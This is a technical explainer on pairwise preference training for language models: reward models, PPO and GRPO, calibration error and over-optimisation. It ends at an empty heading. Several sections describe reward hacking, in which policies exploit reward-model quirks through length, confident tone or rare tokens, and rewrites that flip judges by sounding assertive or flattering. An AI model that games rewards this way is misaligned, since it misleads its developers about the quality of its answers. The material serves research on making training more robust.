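# Pairwise preference training for language models: calibration, over-optimisation and comparison with standard RLHF

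## Preference data, standard RLHF and the two problems at issue

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. It uses comparisons because most people can pick the better of two answers to the same question, while nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a second model that scores individual answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Pairwise methods use comparisons further into training. Some reward the language model for writing an answer that is judged better than another, some update its weights directly from the recorded choices, and some use one model to both write and judge answers.

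Two complaints about standard RLHF motivate much of this work. The first is poor calibration, meaning that the same score may mean different things for different prompts. The second is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, where the language model learns to write answers that score well but are no better, or are worse. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) raise both in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* and propose a pairwise method to address them.

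### From a comparison to a score

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" Answer A is six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. Answer B is to boil the egg until it is done. A labeller picks A. Both answers come from the *policy*, the language model being trained. The policy usually starts as a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. They keep a frozen copy of this starting model, the *reference policy*, to measure how far training moves the policy from it.

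OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected preference data at scale. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the project hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers for each of some 33,000 training prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Many of the recorded choices could therefore have gone the other way with a different labeller, so a sensible model of the data has to predict the probability of each choice.

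The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A *scalar reward model* is a network $r_\phi$ that takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number in place of that hidden quality. Developers fit it by minimising

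$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Say the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted win probability for A is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the pair adds $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ to the loss. Had the labeller picked B, the pair would have added 1.17, and the next training step would have pulled the two scores together more sharply. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, so 0.8 amounts to odds of about 2.2 to 1.

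Giving each answer a single score is a strong assumption. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways in which human choices violate it. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when a different attribute decides each comparison. No set of single scores can reproduce this pattern. Labellers can also want different things, in which case the fitted score describes an average that may match none of them.

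### From a score to a training signal

In the next stage the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective also charges the policy for drifting away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

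Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the charge as a way to keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring texts. They also write out the known exact solution:

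$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the egg example, the optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, then at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes A about 2.2 times as often as B, which matches the labellers' odds of preferring A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is weaker and the ratio is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000 to 1, so a mild preference becomes near certainty.

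Computing that solution would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers approach it by reinforcement learning, for many years with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO works token by token, and for each token it needs an *advantage*: how much better things turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a further network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward still to come from a partly written answer. With $s_t$ for the prompt and the text so far, $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ and $V$ for the value model's prediction,

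$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate leans on the value model. (The general formula has a discount factor as well; RLHF conventionally sets it to 1.) At $\lambda = 1$ the sum collapses to something simple, the reward that actually followed minus the reward that the value model predicted. If the value model expects 0.8 on the egg prompt, answer A has an advantage of +0.4 at its first token and answer B one of −0.4, leaving the KL charge aside.

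PPO then maximises, averaged over tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

with $\rho_t$ the ratio of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clipping because without it a single update can be far too large. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, pushing a good token beyond 1.2 times its old probability brings no further gain. The clip restrains each step, whereas the KL charge restrains the total distance travelled.

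The value model is expensive. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn predictions for every token from a score that arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper's experiments, and every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage:

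$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers to the egg prompt score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1, their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about 1.2, −0.4, 0.6 and −1.4. The group mean replaces the value model's estimate of the expected reward. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

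With only two answers in a group, dividing by the standard deviation always makes the advantages +1 and −1, whether the scores differ by 0.8 or by 0.01. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Prompts on which the answers' scores hardly vary still get inflated advantages, a broader problem described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Dropping the division removes that bias but also shrinks the signal from hard prompts on which only a few answers succeed.

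### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to every score on the egg prompt gives A 6.2 and B 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the win probability is still 0.69 and the loss is still 0.37. The two scorings therefore fit the data equally well. The same would be true if the scores on every other prompt were shifted by different amounts, because labellers never compare an answer about eggs with an answer about tax law. The comparisons determine the differences between scores within a prompt, but not where zero falls on each prompt. Developers typically set the zero by shifting all the model's scores by one constant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this constant gives the labellers' own demonstrations an average score of 0.

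Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward shift which depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the exact solution above, the factor $e^{5/\beta}$ multiplies every answer's probability on the egg prompt equally, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This makes the shift less alarming than Xu and colleagues suggest. They warn that the training algorithm may not account correctly for what the size of a reward means on different prompts, and that training may become unstable. The shift doesn't affect GRPO at any step, because the group mean rises by 5 along with the scores. *DeepSeekMath* presents the group comparison as a natural fit for reward models trained on comparisons.

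PPO is more affected by the missing zero because its value model has to learn that egg answers are worth about 5.8, not 0.8. Until it does, A gets an advantage of 5.4 and B one of 4.6, so the update makes both answers more likely and reinforces the bad one almost as strongly as the good one. These errors cancel over many samples, because adding a constant to all rewards on a prompt does not change the expected direction of the update, but they add noise in a single batch with only a few samples per prompt. The missing zero can therefore make PPO slower and less stable, depending on how quickly the value model learns, but it does not affect GRPO.

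The complaint is more serious if a reward model exaggerates the gaps on some prompts, for example by giving a difference of 0.8 to one close call and a difference of 3 to another that labellers find just as close. PPO would then put more weight on the second prompt for no good reason. This error can be measured, because the comparisons constrain the gaps.

### The senses of calibration and unification

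That measurable property is *preference calibration*, which means that predicted win probabilities match how often people choose that way. A judge is calibrated at 0.69 if labellers side with the favoured answer in about 69% of the pairs for which it predicts 0.69. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the mismatch over all levels. *Cross-prompt comparability* holds if a score of 1.2 stands for the same quality on the egg prompt as on the tax prompt, and it fails if the zero point of the scores shifts between prompts. *Confidence calibration* is a property of the policy, not the rewards. It means that about 80% of the answers the finished assistant marks as 80% certain should be correct.

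None of these properties guarantees the others. Shifting the egg scores leaves preference calibration unchanged but makes scores incomparable across prompts, and training on a judge with well-calibrated probabilities could still produce a policy that sounds certain about everything. Xu and colleagues' complaint that scalar rewards lack calibration across prompts is mainly about comparability. A low ECE would not resolve it, because ECE depends only on score gaps within a prompt and cannot detect a zero point that shifts between prompts.

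"Unified" is also ambiguous. In the title of Xu and colleagues' paper, it means that both stages use the same comparison format: the reward model judges two answers together, and the policy's reward is the predicted chance that its answer beats a fixed one. The reward model and the policy remain separate networks with separate losses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains one set of weights with one loss. It rearranges the exact solution so that the policy's probabilities replace the reward, and the Bradley-Terry loss then trains the policy itself. A single network can also write answers, judge them under a different prompt, and learn from those judgements.

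Developers can freeze a separate judge, test it on held-out pairs and swap it for another. DPO has no judge to examine apart from the policy. When one network both writes and judges, every update to its writing may also change its judging. Raheja and Pochhi use "unification" in yet another sense, for a scheme in which many preference losses are special cases of one formula. This result is algebraic and is compatible with any of these arrangements.

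### Over-optimisation

Training over-optimises when the learned preference signal, or the model's fit to it, keeps improving while quality by an independent standard stalls or falls. Typical symptoms, according to Lambert's slides for a course on RLHF, are long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to trigger quirks of the reward model. The training curve looks healthy throughout, so detecting the problem requires an independent judge, called the *gold evaluator*. Human labels are the obvious choice, but collecting enough of them at every stage of dozens of training runs costs too much.

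Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a synthetic set-up. The models date from the GPT-3 era and the numbers are out of date, but the design and the curves remain the reference point. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, or "gold" scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They trained *proxy* reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy while recording the gold score. They optimised either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, without changing any weights.

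With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $R$ for the gold score relative to the start, the curves that fitted were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality climbs at first and $b$ sets how fast the gains turn into losses. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ in the RL curve, values chosen only for illustration, the slope $a - b - b\log d$ reaches zero at $d = e^{a/b-1} = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. The KL divergence there is about 20 and the gold score is 1.8. Beyond that point more training makes the answers worse, and at a KL divergence of about 148 the gold score is back to its starting value, despite the apparent progress on the proxy.

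Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its prediction held when they then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. They are less confident in the RL curve, which cannot be right near $d = 0$ because its slope there is infinite. Both formulas are worth checking in the original paper, since later accounts can misstate them. Raheja and Pochhi, for instance, attribute to the RL experiments a curve with a term in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ minus a term in KL. That is a parabola in $d$, the shape the original paper gives for best-of-$n$, and at large $d$ it falls much faster than the RL curve. Over a limited range the two shapes can be hard to tell apart. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted both to results from DPO and similar methods and found about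 the same error.

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. In the RL runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy size and let only $b$ shrink as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

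The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation. It raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but it did not improve the gold score at that divergence, so its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so it is risky to judge which of two different training methods is more robust by comparing them at equal KL.

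Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality, as opposed to a levelling off, mainly to the policy reaching answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers tended to win within the usual range of lengths in the training data, the proxy will keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. They show that if the proxy were instead the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, harder optimisation would waste some effort on the noise, but the gold score would keep rising.

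Calibration and over-optimisation were also separate problems in these experiments. The gold model's labels did not show how close each comparison was, so the proxies' win probabilities were miscalibrated. The researchers corrected this after the experiments by rescaling the proxies' scores against the gold model's own probabilities. Rescaling cannot affect best-of-$n$, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and they argue that it probably would not have mattered for their RL runs either. It improved the probabilities on familiar pairs but did not make the proxies more accurate on answers they had never seen.

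The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard is a synthetic judge. This leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people actually want, and the judge may share blind spots with proxies of the same architecture. One example in the paper's appendix is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy selected the correct answer, a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it selected a muddled passage about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

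## Training a reward model that compares two answers

A scalar reward model is trained on pairs, but it scores each answer separately. A *pairwise reward model* takes the prompt and both answers together and predicts which answer people would prefer. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance built theirs as a *generative reward model*, which outputs its prediction as text, in this case a single "yes" or "no". They call the whole method Pairwise-RL.

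### The yes/no question

The model receives the prompt, the two answers and a question of the form "Is answer A better than answer B? Answer yes or no." Developers can add a rule for prompts that need special criteria, though they usually leave that slot empty. Write $p_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x,a,b)$ for the probability of "yes" when the question is whether $a$ is better than $b$. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on the verdict word:

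$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(v_i \mid x_i, a_i, b_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the word that matches the labeller's choice. If the labeller picked egg answer A and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, the loss is 0.36. A Bradley-Terry model that predicted 0.70 for the same pair would have the same loss. What differs is where the 0.70 comes from. The scalar model computes two scores separately and subtracts them, while the pairwise model can check one text against the other before it commits to a number.

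Xu and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work better. The first is that a yes/no question keeps the language model's original output layer and uses its existing ability to answer questions about a passage, whereas developers building a reward model usually replace that layer with a new one that produces a score. Xu and colleagues also argue that a relative judgement is easier than an absolute one and should be more reliable on unfamiliar prompts, because the model doesn't have to keep its scores on a consistent scale.

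The format has a known weakness, *position bias*: a language model may favour whichever answer comes first (or second), whatever the two answers contain. Xu and colleagues put each pair into the training batch twice, once in each order, so a model that favours a position gets one of the two copies wrong. They also add a penalty for inconsistent verdicts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x_i,a_i,b_i) - p_\theta(\text{no}\mid x_i,b_i,a_i)\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$$

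If a consistent judge assigns probability 0.70 to "yes" for "Is A better than B?", it should also assign 0.70 to "no" for "Is B better than A?". If it assigns 0.60 instead, the penalty adds 0.001 (a weight of 0.1 times the squared difference of 0.01) to a cross-entropy of about 0.43. Even for a badly biased judge, with 0.95 in one order and 0.30 in the other, the penalty adds only 0.04 to a cross-entropy of 0.63. Most of the consistency therefore probably comes from training on both orders. Xu and colleagues keep the weight small to preserve some difference between positions, and they report no run without the penalty. They trained the model on 261,760 pairs labelled by people.

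### Averaging the two orders

Some position bias survives training, so Pairwise-RL also asks the question in both orders when it uses the model. The win probability of $a$ over $b$ is the average

$$p(a \succ b \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x,a,b) + p_\theta(\text{no}\mid x,b,a)\big)$$

Averaging 0.70 from one order and 0.60 from the other gives a win probability of 0.65. If the two answers are identical, swapping them doesn't change the question, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" come from a single prediction and add up to 1. Their average is therefore always 0.5, however biased the model is. The win probabilities of A over B and of B over A also always add up to 1. Both results assume that the model puts no probability on words other than "yes" and "no", or that the developers rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1.

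Averaging A's win probability over the two answer orders removes the advantage of a position but does not fully restore the probability that an unbiased judge would have given. Suppose the judge's unbiased log-odds for A are 2, a win probability of 0.88, and position bias adds 2 in one order and subtracts 2 in the other. The two probabilities are then 0.98 and 0.50, and their average of 0.74 correctly favours A but is too close to 0.5. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.88 in this example.

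*Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a cruder remedy in some of its benchmark tests. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and an answer wins only if both verdicts favour it; otherwise the result is a tie. This protects against a confident verdict caused by the order of the answers, but it ignores how confident the judge was. If the judge gives an answer a win probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.45 in the other, this rule records a tie, while averaging gives a win probability of 0.675.

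### Accuracy against a scalar model

Xu and colleagues compared their model with a scalar reward model on three sets of labelled pairs. The first is an internal Chinese dataset similar to the training data, the second has unfamiliar prompts, and the third is RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model favours the answer labelled as better.

| Test set | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, other order | Pairwise, averaged | Scalar |
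|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.658 |
| Out of distribution | 0.744 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.709 |
| RewardBench | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.910 | "comparable" |

When its judgements are averaged over both answer orders, the pairwise model is more accurate than the scalar one by 3.7 points on familiar data and 3.5 points on unfamiliar prompts. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so an accuracy near 0.7 need not mean a poor judge. On familiar data, about a third of the lead comes from averaging, which takes a second pass through the model. On unfamiliar prompts, answer order still shifts accuracy by almost 4 points, and in its worse order the pairwise model is slightly less accurate than the scalar one. Averaging there only matches the accuracy of the better order, although Xu and colleagues write that it consistently beats both.

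They call RewardBench relatively simple, which may explain why the lead disappears there. *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor, reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

These results support a modest gain in accuracy, but they do not show what caused it. The pairwise model, unlike the scalar one, sees both answers and replies in words, and the paper tests no model with only one of these changes. It also gives no error bars. The table does not show whether predictions of 0.70 are correct 70% of the time, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls.

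### Bare verdicts, written reasoning and voting

Many generative judges write an analysis before they give a verdict. This lets the model check a calculation or look for a missed instruction, but it has to generate hundreds of words instead of one. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit for a judge with 8 billion parameters that scores one answer at a time. Its average accuracy on two benchmarks was 74.0% with a written critique and 71.6% when they trained it to give only a score.

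The win probability is harder to estimate when the model reasons before giving its verdict. Once the written analysis favours one answer, the probability of the verdict word is usually close to 0 or 1, even if a second analysis of the same pair would have led to the opposite verdict. Developers can therefore sample several analyses and use the share that favour answer A as its estimated win probability. If six of eight do, the estimate is 0.75.

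Voting reduces random errors but does not correct mistakes that most of the analyses share. If each analysis of a pair has an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 35% of the time, so voting makes the judge less accurate on such pairs.

Song and colleagues averaged several scores per answer from a judge with 32 billion parameters. Its accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one score to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. Part of that gain came from breaking ties, which don't arise when a judge has to choose between two answers. The judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of cases with one score per answer, and in 0.47% with eight.

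*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate vote with a pairwise judge. The model writes eight analyses of a pair. The procedure selects the analysis with the highest confidence, measured on the least certain tenth of its tokens, and the model compares each of the other seven with it. Only analyses that win this comparison count in the vote. Average accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 76.6% to 77.3% for one with 8 billion. These gains are small given that the method generates 15 texts per pair (eight analyses and seven comparisons). Qin and colleagues also report that the full method, including its training, improved on leading generative judges by 10.2 points in a test of position bias.

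A judge can pick the better answer for faulty reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. Typically, 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example, the judge picked the better of two essays on the French Revolution but called both factually correct, while the human critic had found errors in the worse one.

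Wang and colleagues argue that when a judge chooses between two answers, reinforcement learning can easily reward bad analysis. A judge that guesses is right half the time, whereas a wrong derivation rarely produces the right answer to a maths problem. The judges became more accurate when the researchers also rewarded critiques for resembling those written by humans.

The exact rates are uncertain, because a language model compared the critiques with the human ones, and a critique can differ from the human one without being wrong. Song and colleagues report a better result for their own judge, with 96% of critiques factually correct, but they had GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet grade the critiques directly. Wang and colleagues tested direct grading on 49 hand-labelled examples and found that it was right 73% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 92% for comparing the main points with a human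 critique.

Written verdicts also sometimes yield no usable preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted an existing pairwise judge to a new dataset and could extract a preference from only 63% of the 4-billion-parameter version's outputs and 40% of the 8-billion-parameter version's. Pairwise-RL avoids this problem by reading the probability of "yes" directly.

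### Cyclic preferences and distracting features

Judging in both orders addresses position bias, but pairwise judges can also be inconsistent across pairs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models compare answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The 8-billion-parameter model preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model did the same in 7.6%. A scalar model cannot be inconsistent in this way, which is an advantage if the inconsistencies are errors. When people's own preferences are circular, only a pairwise judge can reproduce them, but developers then have no obvious way to rank the answers.

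In their main experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of *distractors*, features that should not affect the verdict. They used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with responses from six chatbots, and recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. They then told another model, o3-mini, to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts or correcting its errors, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. They ran the test once with the judge comparing the two answers directly and once with it rating each answer alone from 1 to 7.

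The rewrite turned the loser into the winner in about 35% of direct comparisons and 9% of cases where the answers were rated separately. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and the larger ones were not reliably harder to flip. In direct comparisons, the average flip rate was 33% for the small Llama and 38% for the large one, but 38% for the small Qwen and 32% for the large one. The judges had seen every pair in both orders, so this remedy for position bias did not protect against the rewrite.

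Part of the 35% flip rate may be due to real improvements in the answers. A capable model that rewrites a weak chatbot's answer may also make it clearer, and a direct comparison would detect that. The three kinds of rewrite produced almost the same flip rate, between 34.9% and 35.5%, which would be a coincidence if tone alone were responsible.

A second test avoids this difficulty. Tripathi and colleagues simplified 400 prompts from IFEval, a public benchmark for following instructions. Each prompt had three formatting instructions, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, so a program could check whether an answer complied. When both versions of an answer followed every instruction, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons but gave equal ratings in 85% to 93% of cases. The ratings were still fine enough to register differences in compliance. When one answer broke an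 instruction and sounded assertive, judges using ratings identified the compliant answer about as well as before, while direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the bad answer had broken only one or two of the three instructions.

This is a serious warning about using an off-the-shelf chatbot as a pairwise judge, because a policy in training could learn an assertive tone far more easily than it could learn to be right. It is less clear how far the warning applies to Pairwise-RL, since Tripathi and colleagues prompted general-purpose models, whereas Xu and colleagues trained theirs on human choices. Such training could weaken the bias, or strengthen it if the labellers liked confident answers. Separate ratings have their own drawback in reinforcement learning. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same rating, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing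 from that prompt.

### Pointwise judges trained on pairs

A *pointwise* judge rates one answer at a time, so it has no position bias and its scores cannot form cycles. Scalar reward models are pointwise, and so are generative judges that write a critique of a single answer and then score it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes calibration as the main weakness of pointwise models, and the computation needed to run and combine comparisons as the main weakness of pairwise models. Pointwise models are also harder to train because ratings of single answers are expensive and noisy.

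Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, and Song and colleagues train a pointwise generative judge on ordinary preference pairs in similar ways. The judge writes several critiques of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one, each ending in a score. Suppose the preferred answer's scores are 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the rejected answer's are 5, 7, 6 and 6. A critique of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average of 6, so the critique that gave a 6 earns no reward. A critique of the rejected answer earns a reward if its score is below the preferred answer's average of 7.25, so all four earn one. GRPO then makes the rewarded critiques more likely. In *PaTaRM*, the judge also uses both a fixed set of criteria and criteria written for each prompt.

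Song and colleagues first tried a reward closer to Bradley-Terry, the average of $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$ over pairs of scores, with $s^c$ from the preferred answer and $s^r$ from the rejected one, but training collapsed. The judge kept pushing scores apart after it had the order right, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the problem worse. The all-or-nothing rule gives no extra reward for widening the gap once the order is right, but it also does not tie a gap of two points to any particular win probability.

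Song and colleagues also trained three kinds of judge, all starting from Qwen3-32B and using the same 21,000 pairs, so their comparison is cleaner than the one in Pairwise-RL. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors without being swayed by style, and JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in areas such as maths and coding.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
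| Scalar (Bradley-Terry) | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairwise generative | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| Pointwise generative (*IRPM*) | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

Both generative judges clearly beat the scalar model, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from generating a judgement and less from seeing two answers at once. The pointwise judge leads on JudgeBench by only about a dozen pairs. The pairwise judge's lead on RM-Bench is more informative because that benchmark penalises judges that are swayed by style. A trained pairwise judge therefore need not be more easily distracted than a pointwise one.

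Jian and colleagues trained a scalar model on the same data as their generative judge, but they did not train a pairwise judge on it. With 8 billion parameters, the generative judge scored higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench (78.7% against 70.3%) but lower on RewardBench (84.3% against 86.3%). They then had each judge pick the best of eight answers. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers, the generative judge's picks won 20.0% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, and the scalar judge's picks won 14.7%. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both judges' picks won 59.9%. *CE-RM* (2026) also reports a pointwise generative judge, with 4 billion parameters, that beats larger pairwise judges overall, most clearly on benchmarks that resemble picking the best of many answers.

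The remaining argument for pointwise judges is that they need less compute. Comparing every pair in a group of $n$ answers takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgements, which is 6 for a group of 4 but 2,016 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. Pairwise judges can use fewer comparisons by sampling opponents. In one of Song and colleagues' training runs, a pairwise judge compared each of eight answers with four sampled opponents, making 32 comparisons per prompt, while their pointwise judge made 8 ratings. Their pointwise judge took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for another pairwise judge. It took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning. The scalar model was faster than both.

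Pairwise-RL avoids most of this computation. It compares each new answer with one fixed *anchor answer* to the same prompt, so a group of 64 needs 128 one-word verdicts and no written critiques. But every reward then depends on which anchor the developers chose.

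## Checking whether predicted preferences match real ones

Before using a judge's win probabilities as rewards, developers can test them on pairs kept out of training. The test compares many predictions with labellers' actual choices, because a single choice cannot show whether a prediction of 0.70 was right.

### From held-out pairs to a calibration error

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a winner and a loser. If developers checked calibration using only the predicted probability that the winner beats the loser, the predicted event would happen every time, and a well-calibrated judge would look far too cautious. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, therefore counts every pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the second copy needs no extra computation, but a judge that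 reads both answers together has to run in both orders.

Developers then sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ they compare the average prediction with how often the predicted answer won. Expected calibration error weights each gap by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed}(B_m) - \text{predicted}(B_m)\big|$$

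Here is an example with 400 pairs, showing the judge's predictions for the answers it favoured:

| Predicted | Pairs | Favoured answer won | Gap | Share of pairs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 58% | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.105. Including the second copies does not change this, because if a prediction of 0.95 came true 80% of the time, its second copy is a prediction of 0.05 that came true 20% of the time, and the gap is 0.15 for both.

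A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequencies against the predictions. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge is overconfident, so its curve is too flat, with points above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident judge's curve is S-shaped and too steep in the middle.

Chance alone produces some calibration error. In a bin of 100 pairs with a true rate of 70%, the observed rate will often be off by 4 or 5 percentage points. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so an overestimate in one bin doesn't cancel an underestimate in another. A perfectly calibrated judge that made the same 400 predictions would typically have an ECE of about 0.024.

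Pooling different prompts can also hide errors. Suppose a judge predicts 0.70 on equal numbers of cooking and legal prompts, and people agree with it 90% of the time on the cooking prompts but 50% of the time on the legal ones. The observed rate in that bin is 70%, so the gap is zero. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather forecast with the same fault. It rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast overall, but on 20% of them in one season and 40% in another. Calculating a separate ECE for each kind of prompt would expose such errors.

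### Accuracy, the Brier score and temperature scaling

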